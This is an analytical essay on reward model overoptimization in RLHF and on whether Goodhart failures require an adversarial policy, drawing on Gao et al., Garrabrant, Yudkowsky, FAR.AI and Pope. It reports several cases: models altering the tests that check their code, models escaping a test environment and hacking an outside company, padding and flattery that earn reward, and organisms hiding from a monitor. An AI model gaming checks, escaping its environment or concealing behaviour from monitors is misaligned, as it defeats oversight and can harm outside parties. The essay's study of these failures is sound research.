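In an invented example, half of all answers are correct, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

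| Answers we keep | Share that are correct |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Score above 0 | 63% |
| Score above 2 | 50% |
| Score above 3 | 25% |
| Score above 4 | 6% |

Light selection improves the answers, while heavy selection leaves almost only mistakes, which is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw. This can happen even when the answers resemble the reward model's training data, as long as its scores are less consistent for bad answers than for good ones. Gao and colleagues may have overstated the role of distribution shift, but this alternative explanation doesn't involve an adversary either.

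### What "actively manipulates" adds and leaves out

Gao and colleagues took their four categories from Manheim and Garrabrant but changed the definition of the adversarial one. Their definition requires the policy to actively manipulate the proxy, and they thought their own models were too weak to do that.

Garrabrant's 2017 definition and the joint 2018 definition both start with an agent that has a different goal, and the agent can be anyone. The 2022 definition covers only the policy, doesn't mention a goal, and turns on capability. A weak agent with its own goal could be an adversary under the 2018 definition if it caused the breakdown, but Gao and colleagues ruled out their policies for weakness alone, without discussing what goals the policies might have had.

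The definitions classify some policies differently. A very capable policy might want only a high score and work out its reward model's mistakes to get one. It fits the 2022 definition because it manipulates the proxy on purpose, but the strict reading of the 2018 paper excludes it because its only goal is the developer's own metric. Another policy might drift into padding its answers because padding earns reward. The incentive reading of the 2018 paper would count this as a Cobra effect, and the 2022 definition would not, because the policy isn't actively manipulating the proxy.

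The claim depends heavily on the word "actively", which Gao and colleagues don't define. Any answer that earns an undeserved score manipulates the proxy in a loose sense. Their citation of *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that they meant a policy that itself searches for the proxy's weaknesses.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" excludes adversarial Goodhart based on a judgment about the models of 2022, which it did not test. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that no adversary was present. But if the judgment was right, which seems very plausible for models of that size, overoptimization happened without an adversary.

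### Overoptimization with a frozen model

The best-of-n result doesn't depend on that judgment. Gold reward still rises and then falls as the developer draws more answers, though nothing else changes. The model that writes the answers has the same weights at n = 60,000 as at n = 1. It never receives a score, and the reward model can't influence what it writes.

The model wrote the bad answer as one of thousands, and a sorting step selected it. The model can't have learned what its grader scores highly or acquired a new goal from an incentive.

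Best-of-n sampling can make answers worse even when n is fairly small. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about how often human annotators disagree. Answers started to get worse once n passed 16. The effect doesn't even require a language model. In a toy example in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the outputs are numbers, and each number is its own proxy reward. Choosing the largest of n numbers still has a "hacking threshold", beyond which increasing n lowers the true reward.

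We could object that best-of-n is too mild to tell us much about reinforcement learning. It can only choose among answers that the starting model already gives. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step and builds on each change, so it can reach answers that the starting model would practically never write. Gao and colleagues similarly describe best-of-n as a very local search. During training, a policy might learn something about its reward model that a frozen model could not.

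If that learning had made the policy more like an adversary, we might expect reinforcement learning to give worse answers than best-of-n at the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues compared the two and found broadly similar curves of gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward reached a higher peak. This is only one comparison, with small models, but it gives no sign that the trained policies exploited the proxy in ways that simple selection did not.

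Another variation, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, policies trained with DPO and related methods get worse as they move further from their starting point, much as policies trained against a reward model do. Such a policy has fitted a limited set of comparisons and moved too far on that basis, with no separate grader to fool.

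This counts against the idea that overoptimization requires a policy that knows or wants something. It is compatible with the view that the search is the adversary, since drawing 60,000 answers and keeping the top scorer is a search.

### Whether larger policies exploit the reward model more

An adversary should get better at exploiting the proxy as it becomes more capable. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, first against a small proxy reward model and then against a much larger one. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain from optimization. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

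"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports the surprising result that larger policies did not overoptimize more than smaller ones, and offers a possible explanation. We can think of RLHF as a Bayesian update in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. A larger policy has a better prior because it is a better model of how people write good answers, but the evidence contains the same errors. On this account, the amount of overoptimization depends mainly on the reward model.

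This result supports the view less than it appears to. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also believed that both policies were too weak for adversarial strategies. If so, we would expect both to exploit the reward model equally even if a stronger policy would behave differently. The best-of-n half of the comparison provides no evidence about learning, because best-of-n sampling does not train the policy. An adversary waiting for a better opportunity would also have no reason to exploit the reward model more during training.

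Two experiments from 2026 cover more model sizes, and their results suggest different conclusions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The grader was a fairly weak language model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they used three stronger models to check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. At first, all three models rejected about 39% of these new marks. By the end of training, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points for all three policy sizes.

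The grader made much more difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy against a stronger grader, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. They also sorted more than 53,000 wrong credits by type. One common type was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The mix of types hardly changed during training, although the total grew. The policy seems to have produced more of every type. If it had been learning its grader's weaknesses, we might have expected it to shift toward the easiest ones.

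Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a less consistent pattern. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with a 4-billion-parameter judge choosing the better story in each pair. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. When the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy peaked at about step 130 and the next largest at about step 320. The two smallest were still near their best when the recorded training ended, after about 460 steps. When the training judge gave only a verdict, larger policies did better.

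If larger policies found a judge's weaknesses sooner, we would see roughly the first of these patterns. Raychev and colleagues mention that possibility but say their data don't identify a mechanism. They also counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. A larger policy that moves further with each step will peak after fewer steps even if it exploits the judge no more than a smaller one does. For now, the evidence on policy size is mixed, and the argument from best-of-n is much better.

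### How far the comparisons can take a policy

The 2022 formulas describe what happens as optimization increases, but Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as:

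√min(log M, K)

The theory behind this contains no agent. It treats the possible responses as a large set of items whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable as answers. The developer sees the results of M comparisons and has to choose well. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most:

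σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit comes from the KL budget, because a policy that has to stay close to its starting point can shift only so much probability onto good responses. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Even a perfect ranking of those responses would give a limited gain, since the best of N independent normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Once K exceeds about log(pM), the data can't support any further improvement.

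The limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, so a cleverer policy can't get around it. It explains why gold reward should stop rising, but not why it falls. In the proof that the limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data. A response that nobody has compared with anything gets an average score. With that proxy, a policy's expected gold reward always equals its expected proxy reward, so harder optimization can't lower expected gold reward. A real reward model also gives high scores to answers that its data barely cover. Some of those scores are wrong, and these errors cause gold reward to fall.

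Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192. The square root of log M fit the results very well, explaining 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. But log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that extra data brings diminishing gains. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) grows by only about 40%.

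The fits were similar when the sampled answers were reweighted as an ideal KL-penalized policy would weight them. No policy was trained, so we don't know yet whether the rule holds for ordinary reinforcement learning. Where the rule has been tested, though, the whole process can be described as picking winners from a set of random draws using noisy comparisons.

### The policy does what training rewards

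The 2026 essay on reward hacking as institutional design gives the same view in more general terms, though it grants that a policy is in some sense adversarial to its reward model. It argues that "hacking" is the wrong word for what happens and "misspecification" a better one. The policy finds high values of the reward function, as training is supposed to make it do, but the developers don't like where those values are. Training gives the policy no signal of this, and instead makes an unwanted solution more likely when the policy finds one that scores well.

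*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The mistake was there before anyone optimized a policy against the model. A policy that then apologizes too much is following the only instructions it received, which are the reward model's scores.

The argument also covers behavior that looks more hostile. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses OpenAI models that learned to alter the tests meant to check their code. When the grader checked only whether the tests passed, cheating attempts rose to nearly 80%. When a stronger grader penalized cheating, the trained policy didn't cheat. *The Policy Cliff* calls the cheating a "perfectly rational policy" for the reward the developers had actually written, though it also calls the strategy deceptive.

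A stronger grader helped in that case, but the essay predicts that better reward models won't solve the problem for good, because the policy and the reward model learn from different sources. A policy can get as many scores from its reward model as the developer has the compute to produce. The reward model learns what people want from human judgments, and it can't produce more of those. For example, Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, which is more than a million scores, with proxies that had learned from at most 300,000 comparisons. The scores contain no new information about what people want, but the policy is trained as if they did. The essay therefore predicts that updating the reward model against the policy will help for a while and fail under enough optimization. It acknowledges that each human judgment may generalize much further than each score, which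 would make the difference in quantity matter less.

Sometimes developers have the information they need but don't build it into the reward. The essay's main example is an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked an outside company. As the essay reconstructs it, the developers had accidentally given the models a task that was impossible to do honestly, because some of the necessary files were missing, and the verifier was too crude to detect this. Everyone involved would have agreed that hacking another company was wrong, and a language model used as a judge would have classified it as wrong too, but the reward did not take this into account.

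This supports the claim that the reward was at fault, but it also shows the argument's limit. The essay distinguishes odd tricks that work in one environment from hacks that generalize, and it puts the behavior of recent frontier models in the second group. These models seem to have learned that getting around the rules is often useful. A faulty reward can explain why training reinforced such behavior. But if a policy then tries the same thing on a new task with a different grader, it has carried something over from training, which could be either a habit or an aim.

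## The view that optimization is adversarial without intent

Some people accept that overoptimization needs only selection and a flawed reward model, but still call it adversarial. They consider the search itself the adversary, because whether an attacker or a training run finds the reward model's errors makes little difference to the developer.

The argument comes from computer security. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made it in 2017 in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist.

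### Rare failures and nonrandom search

The professional describes a program that reads one kilobyte of input, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave, and it receives a billion random inputs per second. One input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad, so it would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Someone who understands the program might still find a bad input on purpose.

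The philanthropist concludes that the programmer is in a battle of wits. The professional calls this almost right, but adds that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." A cleverer attacker gains nothing if a program has no failures, but rare failures become a problem once something selects for them nonrandomly.

Best-of-n sampling is an example. Suppose a model gives a certain worthless answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores that answer above all others. A person who reads 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A developer who draws 60,000 answers, as Gao and colleagues did, has a 99.8% chance of drawing it, and best-of-n sampling will select it whenever it is drawn. This is the same answer an attacker would have chosen, even though nothing in the process understands the reward model.

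In the kilobyte example, an attacker can use the program's code to find a failure that occurs once in 10²³⁰⁰ inputs, which blind sampling will never find. An optimizer without that understanding can find a failure only if it is fairly common or if scores rise along the way to it. Whether the optimizer has such scores to follow depends on how training uses the reward model.

Yudkowsky also separates "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from a deeper "security mindset", which means removing the assumptions a design relies on. Suppose a programmer worries that someone will read a file of passwords. Encrypting the file leaves a key that someone could steal. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, which the computer can check a login against but can't turn back into the password, so the design no longer assumes that the file will stay secret.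 Removing assumptions like this can be useful even when there is no attacker.

In RLHF, penalizing long answers and then excessive apologies is like blocking attacks one at a time. A KL penalty is a little more like the hash, because it keeps the policy near its starting point, so the developer relies less on the reward model being right about unfamiliar answers. But the developer still relies on the reward model for familiar answers, and the legal reasoning model got worse while still very close to its starting point.

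### Small errors under strong selection

Garrabrant gave a mathematical version of the argument in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). A number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts numbers below −4.) Selecting the greatest of a million such numbers makes a result above 4 almost certain.

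Another of Garrabrant's examples is about small errors in the target. You draw some numbers at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. With 10 numbers, the one you keep comes from the upper end about 51% of the time. If the target is 0.501 instead, that falls to 49%, so the change hardly matters. With 1,000 numbers the two figures are 93% and 7%, and with 10,000 they are practically 100% and 0%, so an error of 0.002 in the target decides which end the number comes from.

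In the invented case, weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect on the padded answer, although the reward model's error stayed the same.

Garrabrant adds in a note that the point applies beyond adversarial optimization, because "any optimization at all" has drastic effects on small probabilities and errors. A reward model that is nearly always right may therefore not be good enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that developers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide.

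### Learning as pressure on false assumptions

Many readers found this talk of selection too vague. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a later post, tries to answer them by explaining where the pressure comes from. It also sets aside an older picture in which a planner proposes plans and a grader accepts the best-looking one, arguing that modern deep learning doesn't work that way. Best-of-n sampling, however, comes quite close to that picture.

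The post's argument starts from the assumptions that developers make about their data and training process. A true assumption stays true however powerful the learning system is. But if an assumption is false, a more powerful system is more likely to learn that, or to learn something that follows from it. The developers would then be better off with a less powerful system, because they want the system to behave as if the assumption were true, while training moves it toward behavior that fits the facts. The post calls this situation adversarial, whether or not the system is trying to work against anyone.

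One of its examples is a tabletop game whose designer wants long, tactical battles. The players discover that the rules allow them to mix bread, garlic and a healing potion into a bomb that kills every enemy. They have nothing against the designer. They learned the rules, and the designer had wrongly assumed there was no such shortcut.

The post's biological example is an experiment by Michael Wade, who bred groups of flour beetles. In one line he repeatedly selected the groups with the fewest adults, and in another he selected for large size. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds the groups averaged 20 beetles in the first line and 178 in the second. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky reports that adults in the small groups took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than restraining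 their breeding.

In Wade's own description, which the post quotes, the results were more varied. Some of the small populations had a higher rate of cannibalism than the controls, while others developed more slowly or were less fertile. Lower fertility is fairly close to the hoped-for restraint. Selection favored whatever traits each population had that reduced the number of adults, and these sometimes included cannibalism. An opponent who wanted the experiment to turn out badly would have produced cannibalism more consistently.

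A commenter on the post objected that a false assumption can do harm without anyone learning that it is false, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. The commenter added that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. The author replied that the relevant assumptions are about the learning system itself, such as that a model trained only to predict text won't learn long-term planning.

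The commenter has a point about RLHF, which relies on the assumption that high-scoring answers are good. Training can undermine this assumption without the policy learning that it is false, as long as the policy is rewarded for answers where it is false. The post gives an example in which developers reward a very capable programming system for good code and penalize any vulnerabilities they find. If the system writes a program with a vulnerability they can't detect, they give it full reward, and training reinforces vulnerabilities of that kind.

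By the post's test, a system is adversarial if its developers would prefer a less powerful one. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues would have preferred less optimization, but they had no reason to prefer the smaller policy, since the larger one did not overoptimize more. By this test, the optimization was adversarial but the policy's own capability was not.

### A reward model as a helper

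In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI's researchers apply this kind of reasoning to RLHF. They divide a training set-up into a main system, which will act in the world, and helper systems, which developers use to train or check it. In RLHF, the policy is the main system and the reward model is the helper. They estimate the risk that the main system will exploit the helper based on the main system's ability and incentive to do so.

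Ability depends on computing power and information. A main system might have only general information about how the helper works, or it might query the helper or even read its weights. Incentive can come from the helper supplying the signal that training optimizes, or from the main system's situational awareness, meaning that it can detect that it is being trained or tested.

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
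|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, including RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model trained by imitation consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
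| Auditing tools that test or inspect a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The researchers call these ratings subjective. They rate the incentive for RLHF as high because of the training objective. Their adversary may be only gradient descent, so "incentive" can mean just that the optimizer will reinforce exploitation when it happens. Situational awareness is a much stronger condition, and the first row of the table doesn't depend on it.

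The distillation method shows that the direction of optimization matters as well as its strength. The model gets better answers by asking its copies questions they can handle, so optimization steers it away from questions that would make them fail. The auditing row shows that people can also apply optimization pressure. If developers use an audit to decide which training runs to stop or which settings to change, they are selecting models that pass the audit, much as researchers overfit to a test set.

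The table also relies on the assumption that helpers have flaws to exploit, which FAR.AI's researchers support with their own experiments on the board game Go. They trained a policy specifically to beat the program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The policy won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. This is good evidence that a program can perform well on average and still have large weaknesses, although here people deliberately searched for those weaknesses.

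Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues had already connected optimizers with attackers in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They distinguish the two, writing that proxies "can be gamed by optimizers and adversaries," but want the same protection against both. A neural network that has to maximize a utility function learned by another network has an incentive to find the function's errors, as in the search for adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that making proxies robust to optimizers means making them adversarially robust, and recommend regularly testing learned reward functions for loopholes.

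Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish gaming from bad outcomes that neither the person who set the proxy nor the optimizing agent intended, such as users becoming addicted to platforms that maximized clicks. This distinction is not very clear for RLHF, where a policy may pad its answers without intending anything.

Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika extend the idea in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), calling for defenses against large and unforeseen changes as well as small ones. Researchers often study attacks that can change an image only very slightly, but an optimizer doesn't have to obey that limit. They also say that a learned human value function should be safe to optimize if it is fully adversarially robust. That is true only if the function has the right target. A reward model could predict labelers' choices perfectly, with no errors for an optimizer to find, and still reward flattery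 because the labelers like it.

### Proxy failure in brains and institutions

Similar failures occur in systems where nobody is trying to win. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from economics, ecology and neuroscience of what it calls "proxy failure". In each, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The paper's concept of an agent is much less demanding than Manheim and Garrabrant's, since its agents "need not be human or conscious (or even active in any sense)".

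The title refers to an episode similar to the cobra story. In Hanoi in 1902, French officials paid for rat tails, and some residents deliberately bred rats to collect the bounty. Addiction involves no such intent. The brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of an action's value, and a drug raises that signal directly. Here the agents are the brain's representations of possible actions, which compete for reinforcement. The drug strengthens the representations that lead to more drug use, even though they are only patterns of connections between neurons and can't intend to exploit the signal.

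John and colleagues expect pressure toward proxy failure when feedback has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to raise the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. This pressure arises even when the agents are passive, because random variation will sooner or later produce something that raises the proxy using few resources, and selection will keep it.

Oliver Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) simulates competition among agents judged by a proxy. In one version, each agent's working practice is an angle between 0°, where it pursues only the proxy, and 45°, where it pursues only the goal. The population starts evenly spread, with an average of 22.5°. Competition removes agents that do poorly on the proxy, mostly the goal-oriented ones, and replaces them with offspring of those that do well. The average moves toward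 the proxy, and more intense competition moves it faster. The simulation also includes a psychological effect, in which goal-oriented agents become discouraged, but replacement alone pushes the population the same way without any agent changing its mind.

A policy in RLHF is more like this population than like a resident of Hanoi. When John and colleagues classify an example from machine learning, they list the "potential strategies" as the agents, not the system that uses them. In the invented case, the agents would be the sound answer and the padded one, which compete for probability, and the padded answer ends up with more of it.

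They also stress that pressure toward failure doesn't guarantee failure. A proxy may keep tracking its goal, as with some biological signals that an animal can't fake. Selection on the regulator can also keep the proxy useful, since a company with bad performance measures may lose money and have to change them. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update after three days looks like a correction of this kind. The biological and institutional cases are good evidence that proxy failure doesn't require awareness, but we can't infer from them how badly any particular reward model will fail.

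### Pope's objection

In March 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued against importing ideas from computer security into alignment in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He argued that a training process, unlike an attacker, doesn't think about your defense and change tactics to get around it. In his view, security reasoning would be appropriate once a misaligned AI existed, because that AI could reason about the defenses against it, but the possibility of such an AI in the future doesn't make today's alignment work adversarial.

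Pope's main example compares a security measure with an alignment technique. Attackers will adapt to a measure that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none. But gradient descent won't adapt to make an alignment technique less effective, so a technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time nearly solves the problem.

Pope also thinks that machine learning is far more forgiving than security. Swapping two neighboring layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does little damage, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can ruin it. Users attack chatbots with prompts designed to get around the rules, but the chatbot is not the attacker. ChatGPT, for example, doesn't steer ordinary conversations toward prompts that would make it misbehave.

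The distinction between what a system does and what it wants is useful here too. A policy's high scores are not evidence that it would look for new ways to raise them. Water reduces its gravitational energy by flowing downhill, but it doesn't dig out a lakebed to get lower still. Pope uses this comparison for language models that predict text, and it works equally well for such a policy.

The 99% argument is much weaker for a reward model, though. Pope means the success rate of a whole technique, while a reward model is one part of a technique, and the rest of training optimizes against it. In the invented case, the starting policy gave the sound answer 99% of the time, and a single error in the reward model was enough to reverse that. Gradient descent moved the answers toward the error simply because those answers scored well, without adapting to defeat the reward model.

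Pope comes close to granting this. To stop an AI from acquiring bad tendencies, Pope suggests that developers avoid rewarding it for bad actions, but admits this is hard because they often don't know the exact shape of a learned reward function. FAR.AI puts RLHF in its high-risk row because of the same difficulty.

A broader reply is that training is neutral, but developers still have to be careful about what they train for. Training searches for a network that does well on a given objective and dataset. If most objectives that developers might choose would produce a misaligned AI, they need something like a security mindset when choosing one, even before there is any opponent. Keeping failure rates very low could also matter, because even an accidental failure might create a system that then works against its developers.

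Both sides want to avoid creating that opponent. In MIRI's dialogue, the professional says that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something. Pope also wants methods that don't create hostile intelligences, and notes that Yudkowsky shares this aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve. Pope expects training on human text, with methods like today's, to produce a narrow and fairly humanlike range of minds. So they mainly disagree about how often ordinary training goes wrong, and we can't learn that from the kilobyte example or the water comparison.

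### Where an optimizer differs from an attacker

For overoptimization itself, there is a good case for calling the search adversarial. A search for high scores can end up at the same answers an attacker would choose, and a reward model's average accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts what the search will find. A developer who tests a reward model only on typical answers makes the mistake Yudkowsky describes, even if the policy has no representation of the reward model.

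An attacker can do more than search, however. Suppose a developer sees padded answers and adds a penalty for length. In the next training run, the optimizer may amplify some other feature that the reward model overrates, such as a confident tone. An attacker might make the same switch, but it could also anticipate the penalty, save the confident tone for later or try to prevent the change. The optimizer does none of these things, and it responds to a defense only when the defense changes the reward.

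An attacker who knew about a monitor would try to avoid it, but an optimizer gets no reward for doing so if the monitor has no influence on training. The policy's outputs will then escape the monitor only by accident or as a side effect of something that does raise the score. That protection starts to disappear if the developer adds the monitor's verdict to the reward or keeps only the runs that pass.

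Whether a policy has intent affects how much we can expect from fixing problems as they appear. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* discusses the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that any competent developer would have a way to add terms to the objective after unforeseen bad behavior. The post objects that this assumes no powerful adversarial pressure will exploit the gaps in the meantime. Against an optimizer without intent, LeCun's approach has a fair chance when the failures are tolerable, because they show up in the outputs and a developer who measures the right thing can see them. If an agent hid its failures until they were irreversible, the developer would have no chance to correct them.

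Selection can also produce concealment without a planner. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an experiment in which digital organisms, simple programs that evolve, came to detect when someone was monitoring them, "played dead" during the check, and behaved differently afterward. Evolution had no plan to deceive the experimenter, and there is no reason to think the organisms understood what a test was. A policy could acquire a similar habit if training rewarded good behavior only in situations that looked like tests.

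## Does training search for adversarial examples of the reward model?

People who call optimization adversarial often also say that it finds adversarial examples of the reward model. An answer that the reward model overrates meets some definitions of "adversarial example" but not others. The search method also matters, because an attacker may be able to read the reward model's weights, while training normally uses only its scores.

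### Definitions of "adversarial example"

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for images that they had changed too slightly for a person to notice. Starting from an image x that a classifier f labeled correctly, they chose a wrong label l and searched for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

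Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial changes for every image they tried. Random changes worked much less well. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labeled 51% correctly. Networks labeled none of the adversarial digits correctly, although the adversarial changes were only about a sixteenth the size of the random noise. Szegedy and colleagues describe the failures as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom hits.

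Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept the small change in the definition and added intent, describing "intentionally worst-case perturbations". OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, kept the intent but dropped the small change, defining adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake."

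Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted this wording, though they noted that the literature had no consistent definition. They consider an input adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever its other properties. They also listed what different attackers can submit, from an undetectable change to any input at all. An RLHF policy can submit any input to the reward model, but its answers are adversarial examples in their sense only if somebody meant the reward model to make a mistake.

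Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected adversarial examples without an attacker and without altering any images. They downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object, deleted every one that a standard image classifier labeled correctly, and picked clear pictures from the rest. For dragonflies, the deletions reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, of which they eventually kept 80. A classifier that wasn't used in the filtering labeled about 2% of the final 7,500 photographs correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal pictures of the same objects. The photographers weren't trying to fool a classifier, and the pictures are adversarial only because the filter kept the ones a classifier got wrong.

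The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses only the security meaning of "adversarial" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a service, extract private information, or violate a model's integrity by deliberately making it give outputs that suit the attacker. Fooling a reward model would belong under integrity. The taxonomy leaves out failures that happen without an attack, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

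| Source | What makes an input adversarial | A padded answer from ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | A barely visible change to an input that the model had handled correctly | Doesn't qualify, because the policy writes a whole new answer |
| OpenAI; Gilmer and colleagues | An attacker designed it to cause a mistake | Doesn't qualify unless someone, or the policy itself, intends the mistake |
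| NIST | Someone modified it, and the model misbehaves in use | The reward model misbehaves, but nobody modified a sample in order to attack it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A filter kept it because a model fails on it | Comes close, but training keeps it for its high score |

The last row is the nearest match, but Hendrycks and colleagues knew what each photograph showed, so they could select for mistakes. An ordinary training run has no access to the gold reward and selects for high scores, which both good and overrated answers can earn. A policy's highest-scoring answers may therefore include adversarial examples in this loose sense, alongside answers that deserve their scores.

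### What an attack and a training update use

NIST also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as a network's architecture but not its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. Some black-box attackers see only the final label, while others see a numerical score, which they can use to check whether a change has helped.

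A white-box attack on a reward model can calculate the gradient of the score r(x, y) with respect to the answer y, which shows how small changes to the answer would raise the score. With an image, the attacker can adjust the pixels in that direction, but text is made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) that can't be changed by small amounts. Attackers instead use the gradient to pick promising replacement tokens, test them, keep the ones that raise the score, and repeat. They don't need a policy for this, and the text can turn into nonsense unless they add a constraint.

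An RLHF update follows a different gradient:

∇J = E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x)]

J is the policy's expected reward and b is a baseline, often the average score. Both gradients are with respect to the policy's weights θ, and the average is over answers the policy has just written. The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the weights to make answer y more likely. The reward model supplies only the number r(x, y), which determines how far to move in that direction or whether to move the opposite way, so the update would be identical if a person typed in the same numbers.

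The policy update uses the reward model's scores but not its weights, even though the developer usually has both, so the optimizer's access resembles that of an attacker in what NIST calls a score-based black-box attack. Leaving the weights unused protects the reward model less than it might seem to. OpenAI's researchers similarly noted that hiding a classifier's gradient gives attackers fewer clues but doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes.

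An attacker can choose each query to learn something about the target, whereas the optimizer submits whatever the policy currently writes, which changes as the policy is updated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) points out that RLHF keeps using the reward model to score new samples, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Each update can therefore bring the next batch of answers closer to one the reward model scores wrongly, even though no one is looking for errors.

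The reward model is also vulnerable because its weights are fixed before the search begins. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to go first, because the defender can then train on samples of the attack. In RLHF the defender goes first, although a developer who collects fresh comparisons between training runs can retrain the reward model on them.

### The padded answer, one update at a time

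The invented case from earlier shows how little this search requires. The starting policy gives the padded answer B (score 2) 1% of the time and the sound answer A (score 1) otherwise, for an average score of 1.01. Suppose that the whole policy is two adjustable numbers, called logits, that a softmax function turns into these probabilities. Ignoring the KL penalty, the first expected update to B's logit, before multiplying by the step size, is:

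π(B) × (r(B) − J) = 0.01 × (2 − 1.01) = 0.0099

A's logit falls by the same amount. The update is small because B is rare, but it grows as B becomes more common. When the policy gives each answer half the time, the update is 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25, about 25 times as large. Someone watching the training run would see little change for a while, then a rapid switch to padding. The reward and the updating rule stay the same throughout, even though it could look as if the policy had suddenly discovered a trick.

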